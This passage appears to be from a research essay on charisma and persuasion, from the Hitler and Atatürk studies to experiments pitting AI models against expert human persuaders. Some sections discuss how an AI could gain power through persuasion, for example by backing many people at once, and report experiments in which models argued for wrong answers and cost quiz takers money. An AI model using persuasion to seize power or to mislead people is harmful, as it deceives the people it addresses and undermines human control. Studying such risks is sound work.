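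The researchers randomly assigned the groups to one of three conditions. Some workers heard a standard speech and received a fixed wage of £28.40. Others received the same wage but heard a speech with very similar content and many more charismatic tactics (44 in 48 sentences, compared with 16 in 41). The rest heard the standard speech and earned an extra 12 pence for every envelope after the first 220.

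| Condition | Average number of envelopes | Change from standard speech | Average cost per letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard speech, fixed wage | 230.9 | – | 12.3p |
| Charismatic speech, fixed wage | 271.2 | +17% | 10.5p |
| Standard speech, extra pay per envelope | 277.7 | +20% | 13.4p |

The charismatic speech raised output nearly as much as the extra pay did, without raising the wage bill. Spot checks showed no sign that workers had become careless. The same actor gave both speeches to people doing the same job, so the difference can't have arisen because workers attributed charisma to a leader who was already successful.

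The evidence is only moderately strong. Only 106 workers attended. If the style of the speech made no difference, a gap this large would appear by chance about 4 per cent of the time, or 5.6 per cent after allowing for workers having heard the speech in groups, where they might have influenced each other. Controlling for age and sex also weakens the result slightly. But none of the five workers who dropped out had heard the charismatic speech, and counting them as having filled no envelopes makes the effect larger and the evidence for it stronger.

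The mechanism is also unclear. When the researchers showed recordings to about 300 people online, viewers rated the charismatic version as more charismatic, at 5.4 on a seven-point scale versus 4.6 for the standard one. But they didn't find the work more meaningful or report different emotions.

Antonakis and colleagues then ran three laboratory experiments with a game in which four players repeatedly choose how much money to keep and how much to put in a shared pot. The group does best if everyone contributes, but each player does best by keeping the money. Before playing, participants watched a video of an actor urging them to contribute. The charismatic version always produced at least slightly higher contributions. The effect varied a lot in size and was largest, at about 19 per cent, when participants watched the video together. Players' guesses about what others would contribute did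 not seem to explain this. Groups that had watched together were better at keeping their contributions up from round to round.

In a separate study, players of a similar game read messages urging them to contribute. Other students had written the messages in return for a share of the total contributions, and the researchers rewrote some of them to add charismatic tactics. The added tactics had no effect. The study differed from the others in several ways, so it doesn't show that charisma fails in writing, but it is a reason to doubt that the tactics work equally well without a voice, a face and an audience.

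These experiments show that charisma can cause people to do more of what a leader wants, but not that it makes anyone a leader. The envelope-stuffers had already accepted the job, and the person addressing them had a recognised role in the campaign. Few people object to stuffing envelopes for sick children, either. Winning power usually requires persuading people who have not yet agreed to listen, while rivals try to persuade them of the opposite.

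### Hitler's speeches and the Nazi vote

The sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld, a refugee from Europe who had seen the apparent effect of Hitler's propaganda, looked for similar effects in the 1940 American presidential election. He repeatedly interviewed voters in one Ohio county and found that the campaign mostly activated preferences they already had. Other researchers reached similar conclusions, and for decades the usual view was that campaigns have minimal effects.

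American presidential campaigns are a poor place to look for strong effects, though, because both sides usually have skilled people and plenty of money, and their efforts may cancel out. Selb and Munzert (2018), in *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects*, therefore studied Hitler. The authorities feared his speeches, and Bavaria banned him from speaking in public in March 1925. Many other German states followed. After Bavaria lifted its ban in March 1927, he made 455 public appearances in six years, with a total attendance of at least 4.5 million. His party's share of the vote rose from less than 3 per cent in 1928 to more than 37 per cent in July 1932.

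The speeches and the votes rose together, but so did unemployment, and Hitler chose where to speak. Selb and Munzert dealt with this in three steps:

1. They estimated how likely Hitler was to visit each of about 1,000 counties, based on factors such as the number of voters, the closeness of the last result, the distance to an airfield and whether his propagandist Joseph Goebbels spoke there.
2. They paired each county within 10 kilometres of a speech with one that had been about equally likely to receive a visit but did not. They left out the counties next to visited ones, where people might have travelled to hear him.
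3. They compared how much the Nazi vote changed in each pair. If it rose by 15 points in a visited county and by 14.5 points in its twin, the estimated effect of the visit would be half a point.

Most of the estimated effects were less than one percentage point of eligible voters in either direction, and hardly any were statistically significant. Between 1930 and July 1932, when the party made its greatest gains, the estimate was negative. Repeated visits and larger crowds made no consistent difference. More detailed data for 1930 suggest a small gain, but only very close to the venues.

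The clearest effect in the early campaign was on turnout, which in 1930 was an estimated 2.4 percentage points lower in visited areas than it would have been without the visits, mostly at the expense of the Communists. Selb and Munzert think Nazi violence around the events may have kept opponents at home. If so, the rallies worked partly through fear rather than persuasion.

The exception was the presidential runoff of April 1932. The incumbent, Paul von Hindenburg, did not campaign himself and limited campaigning to six days. Hitler hired an aeroplane and spoke 21 times across the country. His appearances seem to have won him votes. The news site IFLScience puts the gain at about one to two percentage points in the areas he visited, but he still lost clearly. One positive result among five pairs of elections could be partly luck, but one would expect an effect in a short campaign against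 an opponent who did not campaign himself.

The study compares places with each other, so it can't detect an effect that was the same across the whole country. For example, Hitler's reputation as a speaker could have raised the Nazi vote in visited and unvisited counties alike by making the party seem exciting to people who had only heard about him. Selb and Munzert reply that newspapers were fragmented, the party's own paper sold poorly and most public media were hostile to Hitler. That makes a large national effect less likely but doesn't exclude one. They also acknowledge that the speeches may have raised money, recruited members or given the party an energetic image.

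### Speech, the medium and the state

*Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) examines how broadcasts affected Nazi support, using the way signals weaken with distance to estimate which parts of Germany had radio access. While the democratic governments broadcast political news that favoured them, Nazi support grew more slowly in places with access. After Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, his party began broadcasting its own propaganda, and by the election of 5 March, radio access was helping the Nazis.

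Control over what listeners heard changed in those five weeks, but Hitler did not become a much better speaker. The wider repression of early 1933 also can't easily explain the result, because Adena and colleagues compared areas with and without radio, and the repression affected both.

Speech, control of a medium and control of a state are easy to confuse because successful dictators end up with all three. A speaker can influence the people who come to hear him, but his rivals can hold meetings too. Whoever controls the radio can also reach people who would never have gone to a meeting, and can keep rivals off the air. A government can reward supporters and arrest opponents, which can make people act as if they were convinced. Once someone has all three, a cheering crowd is very weak evidence of how persuasive he is.

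Holding office seems to have helped the Nazis persuade people more than persuasion helped them gain office. Selb and Munzert conclude that Nazi propaganda became fully effective only after the party had begun to take control of the state, social organisations and the mass media. They cite growing evidence that propaganda under the dictatorship had strong and lasting effects.

*Charismatic Leaders and Nation-Building* (Assouad, 2021) shows what a charismatic leader can add when he already controls the state. Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, the military hero who became Turkey's first president, visited about a quarter of the country's cities between 1923 and 1938 to promote a new national identity. The paper uses birth certificates to measure his influence, because parents could choose their children's names from the "Pure Turkish" vocabulary his government had created to replace words of Arabic and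 Persian origin.

After a visit, the share of newborns with such names rose by 0.45 percentage points, or 7 per cent of its earlier level. The effect grew to almost 1.5 points after fifteen years and later disappeared. Atatürk might have chosen places that were already becoming more nationalist, so Assouad separately examined districts that Atatürk passed through on the way to somewhere else, and found an effect at least as large.

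Most of the visits' effect seems to have come through local cultural centres. Atatürk's party was more likely to open one where he had visited, and the centres themselves increased the use of the new names. The effect was stronger where more people could read and where he met local notables, but weak where he met only ordinary citizens. Assouad concludes that he worked largely by winning over an elite, which then influenced everyone else.

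Assouad cautions that parents under an authoritarian government might choose a name out of conviction, to please officials or because they felt they had no choice. The visits also combined Atatürk's personal appeal with his presidency, so their effect was not due to charisma alone. An earlier version of the study, *Charismatic Leaders and Nation Building*, found that Atatürk's visits did more to spread the language than those of İsmet İnönü, his second-in-command. This suggests that sending just any senior official would not have had the same effect, although İnönü also had a lower office and less military fame.

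### The right person at the right time

People who doubt that an AI system could talk its way to power often appeal to history. Their target is superpersuasion, meaning persuasion clearly stronger than that of the most persuasive humans. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. If some people had an extraordinary general talent for gaining power, a few of them would have risen repeatedly in very different political settings.
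2. Famous leaders rose only once or twice, usually in one country.
3. Their success is therefore better explained by the right person being in the right place at the right time.
4. Political talent probably has a low ceiling, so even a far more intelligent persuader would not do much better than the best humans.

Sceptics support step 3 with individual cases. Hitler rose to power in a country in economic despair whose citizens had little attachment to democracy. Grigori Rasputin, the peasant holy man who influenced the last Tsar and Tsarina of Russia, had unusually vulnerable patrons. The Tsarina was foreign-born and isolated, and she believed he could heal her haemophiliac son. Others at court saw what was happening, and some of them murdered him. Steve Jobs was famous for making people believe what he wanted, but this mostly helped him sell computers and phones, and he had the support of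 a large company and well-publicised product launches.

Step 1 requires evidence that history could hardly supply. A politician needs the right language, citizenship and contacts, which take decades to acquire, so almost nobody gets to try to win power in three unrelated countries. A dictator who rules until he dies never has to rise again, and one who loses power may not survive to try. Since few people have made repeated attempts, the absence of repeat winners is weak evidence.

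These cases are also weaker evidence than they seem, because success that depends on circumstances can depend on talent too. Alexandra was desperate to help her son and might have listened to any healer, but most healers never gained Rasputin's influence over the Russian government. Historians can't rerun 1932 with a duller speaker leading the Nazi party, so they have to guess how much Hitler himself contributed to the outcome.

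Step 4 has some independent support. Skill can reach a very high level in chess because the rules are fixed and players quickly learn whether a move was good. Politics gives slow and noisy feedback, and people become wary once they notice that someone is manipulating them. These are good reasons to expect smaller returns to skill in politics than in chess, but they don't show where the ceiling on political skill is, or whether the best humans are near it.

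The essay *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that luck can't be the whole explanation. Most people who seized great power had been unusually open about wanting it and had pursued it for years. Lenin and Hitler wrote down their plans long before they could carry them out. Such ambition is rare among people in general but common among dictators, which the essay takes as evidence that dictators' own efforts helped bring them to power. Lenin failed for years until the First World War gave him an opening, but someone who keeps trying will be ready when an opening comes.

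The statistical part of this argument is sound. If great political ambition is a hundred times as common among dictators as among other people, then ambitious people are about a hundred times as likely as others to become dictators. But that might only raise their chances from one in a hundred million to one in a million. It also doesn't show that dictators succeeded through skill. Every lottery winner bought a ticket, but that doesn't show that winners are good at choosing numbers. The essay concedes that most people with such ambitions fail, and that Napoleon Bonaparte was more of an opportunist than a planner.

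Its better point is that luck matters less to someone who can make many attempts. If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of succeeding, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 1 per cent, a hundred attempts give a 63 per cent chance of at least one success, and three hundred give 95 per cent. An AI system could make many attempts by backing many people at once, whereas a human politician has only one career.

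This calculation depends heavily on the attempts being independent. Suppose nobody can overthrow a certain government without a severe crisis, and the chance of one in the next ten years is 10 per cent. Then a thousand attempts in that decade have at most a 10 per cent chance of producing a success, because they all depend on the same event. Failed attempts can also make later ones harder. Hitler's failed coup led to his imprisonment, and a single inflammatory speech after his release led to speaking bans across much of Germany. The essay's reply is that a patient actor can wait longer, and that a determined one can help destabilise a stable society, which was a large part of Lenin's programme. Both seem possible, but destabilising a society already requires some of the power that the actor is trying to gain.

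The studies of Hitler's speeches and of radio favour the sceptics on whether a gifted speaker can move a whole electorate by speaking to it. Hitler's appearances changed few votes, even with an enormous advantage in effort, and the same broadcasting network hurt or helped him depending on who ran it. The studies provide much less evidence on whether deliberate, persistent people can work their way into power, because none of them compared ambitious leaders with less ambitious ones or followed people who tried and failed.

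They also did not test persuasion aimed at a few powerful people. Rasputin needed to win over only two people, and Atatürk's visits worked best where he met the local elite. Hitler never won a majority in a free election. His party's votes made him hard to ignore, but he became chancellor because Hindenburg, who had beaten him in the presidential election nine months earlier, agreed to appoint him. County election results can't show what changed Hindenburg's mind.

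## AI against human persuaders in experiments

In a typical experiment on AI persuasion, researchers randomly assign participants to talk to either a language model or a person given the same task, then compare how far each group's opinions move. These experiments don't study how people rise to power, but they let researchers measure a persuader's skill without inferring it from later success.

### Results up to mid-2025

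*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combines seven experiments that directly compared language models with human persuaders. These were the experiments found up to May 2025 that met the inclusion criteria, and they covered 17,422 participants and twelve comparisons. On average, AI led by 0.02 standard deviations of people's individual results, which is compatible with no difference.

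Although the average difference between AI and humans was near zero, Hölbling and colleagues estimate that about three quarters of the variation in results reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance. Model, format and topic had no statistically significant effect individually, which isn't surprising with only twelve comparisons. Five of the twelve used models from the GPT-3 family, which were already old by 2025, and seven tested a single written message instead of a conversation. Nearly half of all participants came from one study. The average is therefore a poor guide to what newer models can do in conversation, though it summarizes the early research fairly.

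Early work also suggested that AI's special strength might be its use of personal information. In a debate experiment by Francesco Salvi and others, one of the seven, GPT-4 received details such as the age, education and political affiliation of some of its opponents. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) cites that experiment as evidence that language models can raise agreement more often than human debaters do. But Akbulut and colleagues describe the later findings on personalisation as conflicting, because some researchers found a clear benefit and others only a small one.

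Human persuaders in these early experiments often had little reason to try hard, and their listeners lost nothing by agreeing. Liu and colleagues gave both groups a financial incentive. In their main experiment, 888 people took a ten-question quiz with two answer choices per question and earned money for correct answers. Some took it alone. The others chatted with a persuader, either another participant or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, who argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others. Human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they had argued for. The quiz takers knew that their partner might be human or AI and that the advice might be unhelpful.

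| Persuader | Correct answers when persuader argued for the right answer | Correct answers when persuader argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.2% | 70.2% |
| Human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

Claude helped quiz takers more than human persuaders did when it argued for the right answer, and misled them more when it argued for the wrong one. Overall, quiz takers followed Claude 67.5 per cent of the time and humans 59.9 per cent of the time. Claude's lead was about 13 percentage points on the first question but shrank by about a point with each further question, while human persuaders stayed about as persuasive throughout. Quiz takers seem to have learned from noticing when Claude was wrong. If they stayed at least 80 per cent confident of the right answer while it argued for the wrong one, they followed it less often afterwards. The same experience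 with a human persuader made almost no difference.

A second model, DeepSeek v3, was not significantly more persuasive than the humans overall. It misled people more often, but the researchers compared it with human persuaders from the earlier experiment, so participants were not randomly assigned to the model or a human.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reported the findings in *Import AI 414* under the heading "Superpersuasion is here" (Clark, 2025). The claim was premature, because Claude had not faced the most persuasive humans. The people it beat were recruited from an online panel and given a bonus, and they wrote an average of 14 words per question.

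Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested AI on voters in the United States, Canada and Poland in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*. According to Akbulut and colleagues, the AI persuaded voters mainly with relevant facts and evidence. This finding is more about how AI persuades than whether it persuades better than a skilled person, but the same explanation recurs when AI competes with experts.

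### Debaters, canvassers and tournament winners

The most demanding comparison so far is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026). Between October 2025 and May 2026, they ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion. They preregistered all four, publicly recording their plans before collecting data so that they could not choose the most favourable analysis afterwards.

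The first three experiments were about British policy. Before and after a typed conversation, participants rated their agreement, on a scale from 0 to 100, with a statement such as that the UK should keep the monarchy or that it should raise the state pension age. Conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and the researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was human. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The persuasive effect is the average change in agreement among people who discussed the statement minus the average change in the control group, in percentage points.

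The AI persuaders were six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Against them, Hackenburg and colleagues set several groups of people:

- laypeople chosen at random from an online panel
- laypeople who had won through a four-round persuasion tournament
- debaters who had competed at world championship level
- professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm.

The experts had time to research the issues in advance and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. The 19 canvassers also received £140 an hour, and the typical canvasser had held about 10,000 conversations with members of the public in their career.

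AI outperformed every group of human persuaders. The professional canvassers achieved a persuasive effect of 6.9 points, and AI's effect was 5.9 points larger (95 per cent confidence interval 4.3 to 7.5), which made it nearly twice as persuasive.

In the first two experiments, participants who talked to a human were more likely to drop out before giving their final rating. If those who left had been the easiest to persuade, the human persuaders would seem less persuasive than they were. The researchers therefore recalculated the results using the assumptions about dropouts least favourable to AI, and AI was still more persuasive.

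Forty-three of the debaters returned for another experiment with a coaching tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could argue with the AI, read its instructions and see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person. They could stop an old transcript at any point to see what the AI would have written there. The coaching helped, but AI still led the coached debaters by 4.1 points.

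Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than the people they tested. All the persuaders were also strangers to the people they addressed, and a message from a friend or a family doctor can be unusually effective. The participants had signed up for paid research, and people who would never agree to such a conversation might respond differently.

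The researchers have narrowed their claim to reflect these limits. The first version of the paper, titled *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, concluded that AI was more persuasive than the most prepared and expert humans they could recruit. Clark, in *Import AI 462*, called the results definitive and asked who would control such a capability. The revised version of the paper adds "in text-based dialogue" to the title and claims a lead only over "the expert humans we tested". The narrower claim is better supported, because the most talented persuaders can probably earn more than £140 an hour elsewhere. Even so, lack of effort is an unlikely explanation for losing to AI by several points after hours of practice, and AI now meets a reasonable definition of superpersuasion, at least for typed conversations about policy between strangers.

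### Speed and the supply of facts

The second experiment also tested why AI won. Some participants talked to an AI that had to roughly match the length and speed of the debaters' messages in the first experiment, with an average of 51 words and 92 seconds per message.

Getting the length right took some ingenuity, because the models followed instructions about word counts only loosely. The researchers corrected the target each day. If *E* is the debaters' average length, *p* is the share of the planned conversations already collected and *M* is the model's average length so far, the next target is

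(*E* − *pM*) / (1 − *p*).

If a model has averaged 60 words over the first 40 per cent of its conversations, its target for the rest is (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6 = 45 words, which would bring the overall average back to 51.

Under these limits, AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0, so a top debater with coaching can match a current AI that is limited to typing like one.

Hackenburg and colleagues think the unrestricted AI won by supplying more information. They used an automated system to count the fact-checkable claims in each conversation, a measure known as claim density. The restricted AI made about 12 claims per conversation and the unrestricted one about 37, or one every 23 seconds in a 14-minute conversation.

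Claim density also correlated with persuasiveness across the different groups of humans and versions of AI. A straight line relating each group's persuasive effect to the logarithm of its average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation. On a logarithmic scale, going from 10 claims to 20 counts as the same step as going from 20 to 40. After the researchers adjusted for claim density, the difference in persuasiveness between humans and AI was no longer statistically significant.

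These claims counted whether or not they were true. Some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. Someone who receives a new claim every 23 seconds has little time to check them, so a false statistic may persuade about as well as a true one, at least until the conversation ends. Hackenburg and colleagues note that AI persuasion could leave people better informed if the claims are accurate. They add that much existing political advocacy is also selective or misleading, so one should compare AI with the persuasion it replaces.

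The evidence for this explanation is good but incomplete. The 89 per cent figure describes averages for a small number of groups, and the fit for individual conversations could be much looser. Limiting how fast and how much the AI could write also removed more than facts, since a persuader with only 51 words may have to choose between answering an objection and acknowledging that it is reasonable, while one with 200 can do both.

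In the policy experiments, the researchers told every model to persuade by providing information, because earlier research had found that strategy the most effective. It's not surprising, then, that the models provided a lot of it. The experiments show that a rapid supply of facts is enough to persuade better than experts in writing, but not how well the same models would have done with stories or flattery.

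### Whether the AI was charismatic

Most people wouldn't call it charismatic to make 37 factual claims in 15 minutes. People known for their charisma tend to repeat a few simple points in memorable ways. But an AI could be charming as well as informative, and the participants' ratings of their conversation partners give some idea of whether it was.

When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the AI down and shortened its messages, ratings of the strength of its arguments and of how much people had learned each fell by about 11.8 points. Ratings of how well people felt understood fell by 6.8 points, and enjoyment fell by 6.4. If the AI had won mainly through warmth, these last two ratings should have fallen the most. The restricted AI scored 7.5 points higher than the unrestricted one for seeming human but was less persuasive, so seeming human was evidently not the source of the AI's advantage.

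This supports the view that information accounted for most of the persuasion, but the smaller drops are not trivial. The unrestricted AI made people feel better understood than the restricted one did, which may have helped it persuade them. In the fourth experiment, about charitable giving, participants also rated AI as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the professional canvassers.

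Such ratings may be partly unreliable, because people who have just changed their minds may give their partner high marks for everything. In the same experiment, participants answered 14 questions covering seven ways of encouraging donations, and AI scored higher than the canvassers on all 14. The researchers had told it to use only one of the seven methods, which was to explain what a donation achieves. Yet its largest lead, 15 points, was for helping people form a plan to act, which it had not been told to do. The model may have used the other six methods unprompted, or the participants may simply have liked it.

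Style also seems to have helped Claude persuade quiz takers. Liu and colleagues analysed the conversations and found that Claude used more words of absolute certainty, such as "completely" and "totally", than human persuaders did, and that quiz takers more often followed persuaders who used more of these words. In their statistical model, the words account for about 1.5 points of Claude's lead. Sounding certain is closer to charisma than reciting facts. But the researchers did not vary the wording experimentally, so the words may only have accompanied something else that made Claude convincing. DeepSeek used even more of them and was less persuasive overall.

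Typed conversations are also a poor test of charisma because they remove the voice, face and audience that charismatic people rely on. A fundraiser who is very persuasive on a doorstep may be only average in writing. Antonakis and colleagues found no effect from adding charismatic tactics to written messages.

Hackenburg and colleagues accept that humans could regain their lead in person, in settings such as courtrooms and negotiations, where rapport and standing may count for more. But they also cite earlier research that makes this less certain. Political messages on video were only slightly more persuasive than written ones, and adding skilled, non-judgemental listening to video conversations did not make them more persuasive. An AI with a synthetic voice and face would also not necessarily be at a disadvantage in speech.

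The experiments did not measure devotion. Participants never had to decide whether to follow the AI, defend it against critics or side with it against the facts. The nearest evidence is from the quiz, where people followed Claude's advice less once they had caught it arguing for a wrong answer. Claude's influence depended on seeming reliable, whereas Weber's charismatic leaders can usually make more than one mistake before they lose their followers.

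### Donations and lasting effects

People can agree with a stranger about the pension age without giving anything up, so the fourth experiment measured donations. Participants talked either to Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest persuader in the earlier experiments, or to one of 18 human canvassers. They could then donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The choice of charity favoured the canvassers, because the firm that supplied them had raised more than £800,000 for it between 2016 and 2023.

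People who talked to a canvasser gave an average of 6.4 pence more than the control group, and people who talked to the AI gave 17.2 pence more. AI persuaded more people to give and raised the average gift among those who gave. Hackenburg and colleagues describe it as about three times as effective as the canvassers. That ratio is uncertain because the confidence interval for the canvassers' effect runs from almost zero to 12.8 pence. The difference of 10.8 pence between AI and the canvassers is more certain, with an interval from 6.4 to 15.1.

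In September 2026 the researchers invited everyone back for a follow-up survey. For most participants, about five to ten months had passed since the conversation.

| Persuader | Persuasive effect immediately afterwards | Persuasive effect at follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points |
| Humans | 7.3 points | 0.4 points |

By the follow-up, the AI's effect had shrunk by about 85 per cent and the humans' by about 95 per cent. The donors received a new £1 bonus and a new choice about giving, and the earlier conversation no longer detectably influenced what they did. The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up, so it deserves somewhat less confidence than the main results. Its results also depend on who chose to come back.

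The steep decline suggests that one conversation with an AI, like a good advertisement, sways people for a while rather than converting them. The decline for human persuaders is a little surprising, because earlier field experiments had found that canvassers could durably change political attitudes by talking to people at length. Those canvassers worked face to face or by phone and often asked people about their own experiences, so a typed discussion of policy may not be a fair test of what they can do.

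How much the decline matters depends on what the persuader wants. A political movement needs members who still believe in it next year, and an effect of 1.9 points won't build one. But a short-lived effect can be enough to win a vote the next day or get a clerk to send a payment, even if the person later has a change of mind. A persuader could also return before the effect wears off, as advertisers do. Hackenburg and colleagues list as a question for future research whether repeated conversations with an AI would add up, or whether people would tire of them as the quiz takers seemed to.

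### Persuading people against their own interests

In 2025, before these experiments began, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at persuading people to act against their own self-interest, particularly if the humans worked in teams and had simple automated tools. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes the same prediction about forecasting political events. They argue that machines greatly outperform humans only at the relatively few tasks where human limitations are severe, such as calculating quickly in chess. At other tasks, including these two, they think success depends so much on chance that skilled humans are already close to the best possible performance.

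The reference to self-interest is essential to the prediction. Someone who wants to use persuasion to do serious harm will usually need another person to take a risk or give something up. An official might have to reveal a password, or an engineer might have to disable a safeguard and lose his job if anyone notices. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that researchers tend to test something much easier. They discuss an evaluation in which some participants only had to say whether they believed a claim and others had to give up a £20 bonus to charity. They point out that people often give to charity of their own accord, so this shows little about whether an AI could talk anyone into something dangerous.

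By that standard, the £1 donations don't settle whether the prediction is right. £1 is a twentieth of the sum that Narayanan and Kapoor had already dismissed. It was also a bonus that participants had only just received, and giving money to sick or hungry children isn't clearly against the interests of someone who cares about them. Getting people to give another 17 pence to a good cause doesn't show that a persuader could get them to hand over their savings for a bad one. The policy conversations are an even weaker test of the prediction, because participants only had to give an opinion.

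The quiz tests the prediction more closely. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and a deceptive Claude lowered their accuracy by 15.1 percentage points, compared with 7.8 for a deceptive human. Claude was thus about twice as effective at persuading people to act in ways that cost them money. This does not refute Narayanan and Kapoor, for two reasons. Their prediction is about trained humans, and the human persuaders had an incentive but no training. The quiz takers also did not knowingly sacrifice anything, because they believed the answers they chose were right.

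Whether such cases count depends on what "against their own self-interest" means. On a strict reading, the person must know that the action is bad for them, while on a looser one it only has to be bad for them. The looser reading seems more useful for judging danger, since fraud victims lose their money while believing they are making a good investment. If it is right, making false claims sound true is a large part of getting people to act against their own interests, and the quiz results suggest that AI can do it.

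It is hard to give people in an experiment a real interest that they could be persuaded to act against. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) reports an experiment that assigned participants a set of preferences and paid them a dollar for choosing the policy that best fitted it. A persuader, either a human or OpenAI's o3 model, earned credit for steering them to a different policy. The researchers had to discard 182 of 413 conversations because the participant had not picked the best policy even before the persuasion started. People rarely make that kind of mistake about their own salary or safety. Preferences assigned on an instruction sheet are easier to misread, and it is probably easier to argue someone out of them.

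The newer results weaken the reasoning behind the prediction, which assumed that skilled humans were already close to the limit of what persuasion can achieve. AI nearly doubled the canvassers' effect on opinions, so the limit is evidently higher than what they achieved, at least when people lose nothing by agreeing. People may resist much more when they have something to lose, which would lower the limit, but that is now a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

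The tie between the coached debaters and the slowed-down AI is easier to reconcile with Narayanan and Kapoor's view. They regard speed as one of machines' few overwhelming advantages, and speed seems to be what AI needed to win. They also wrote that it wasn't clear how much allowance to make for humans' limited patience. With a generous allowance for patience and typing speed, their prediction has arguably held up so far. That allowance seems too generous for practical purposes, because a person who wants to influence others with an AI has no reason to slow it down to 92 seconds a message.

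The experiments also haven't tested the strongest human side the essay describes, a team with simple tools. Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting so that nobody could bring in AI-written text, and they didn't let human persuaders start typing until their partner had replied. Both rules were reasonable, but without them, three canvassers with a searchable file of prepared facts could send far more claims in 14 minutes than one canvasser typing from memory. If AI outperforms experts because it supplies more information, such a team might close much of the gap without being any more charming.

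## Whether AI becomes persuasive by becoming more capable in general

AI's lead over canvassers and debaters might be a by-product of general capability, meaning how well a model performs across all kinds of tasks. If so, a company that wanted only a better programmer would also get a better persuader. Ranking the dangers of persuasion and technical ability separately would then make little sense, because nobody could build a system with only one of them. Persuasiveness might instead depend mainly on training and instructions aimed at it. A criminal could then turn a mediocre model into a strong persuader, and a developer could limit the persuasiveness of a model that excels at science.

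### Model size, training and instructions

Developers first train a language model to predict text (pre-training) and then adapt it (post-training). They often measure its scale by the amount of computation used in pre-training. Larger models are usually more capable, so if persuasiveness increases with general capability, it should also increase with scale.

An early test suggested that making models larger soon stops making them more persuasive. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion with large language models*, had 24 models write 720 messages on ten American political issues and measured the effect on 25,982 people. The leading models were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size or smaller. Their small advantage seemed to come from writing coherently and staying on topic. Those models are now old, though, and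 the people who read their messages could not reply.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of conversations, in which a persuader can answer objections. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 adults in the UK chatted with AI models about political issues, for nine minutes on average. The study covered 19 models and 707 issues. GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive in a chat than in a 200-word message.

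The table compares the factors the researchers examined. The last column gives the change in the share of claims that an automated fact-checker rated accurate.

| Change | Persuasive effect (points) | Accurate claims (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the computation in pre-training | +1.59 | – |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 version | +3.50 | −12.5 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model, open-source models | +2.32 | −2.2 |
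| Choosing replies with a reward model, companies' own models | +0.63 | – |
| Training on persuasive conversations, open-source models | +0.26 (possibly chance) | +4.9 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | +2.29 | −10 to −16 in the most persuasive models |
| Personal information about the listener | +0.43 | – |

Persuasion rose with the logarithm of computation. The fitted line predicts a gain of 1.59 points for each tenfold increase in computation, or about 3.2 points for a hundredfold increase. The relation was clear among models that the researchers had post-trained identically, but not among those that companies had post-trained in their own ways. GPT-4.5 and Grok-3 are probably much larger than GPT-4o, yet the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than either.

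That version also beat the August 2024 version by 3.50 points, although the two are probably the same size. On the fitted line, a gain that large would take about 160 times as much computation (10^(3.50/1.59)). This is good evidence that scale alone doesn't determine persuasiveness. It is weaker evidence that persuasion is separate from general capability, because outsiders don't know what OpenAI changed, and the update may have made the model better at many other things.

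A cleaner test is to train a model only for persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues tried two methods. Training models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations had no clear effect. The other method used a reward model, a second model that scores the first one's output, trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the other person's opinion. At each turn, the persuader drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest score. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-source model, from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

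The result depends more on general capability than it appears to, because the reward model that selected among the small model's draft replies was a version of GPT-4o, a large model. The same method increased the persuasiveness of the companies' own models much less, perhaps because their draft replies were too similar for the selection to make much difference.

Instructions take almost no effort to write, and they increased persuasiveness about as much as the reward model did. Telling a model to use facts and evidence made it 27 per cent more persuasive than telling it only to be as persuasive as it could. Two techniques from research on human persuaders, recasting an issue in terms of the listener's moral values and inviting people to talk about their own experiences, did worse than that basic instruction. Personalisation, which many people fear most, added less than half a point.

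### The cost in accuracy

The models' claims were mostly accurate, with 81 per cent passing the check. But the changes that increased persuasion most tended to reduce accuracy. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on facts and evidence, only 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. They estimate that an AI with the most persuasive combination of settings would shift opinions by 15.9 points, and that about 30 per cent of its claims would be inaccurate.

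The falsehoods don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that carried out the study with several universities, suggests in *How do AI models persuade* that models may make false claims because they have to keep producing claims and eventually run out of reliable ones.

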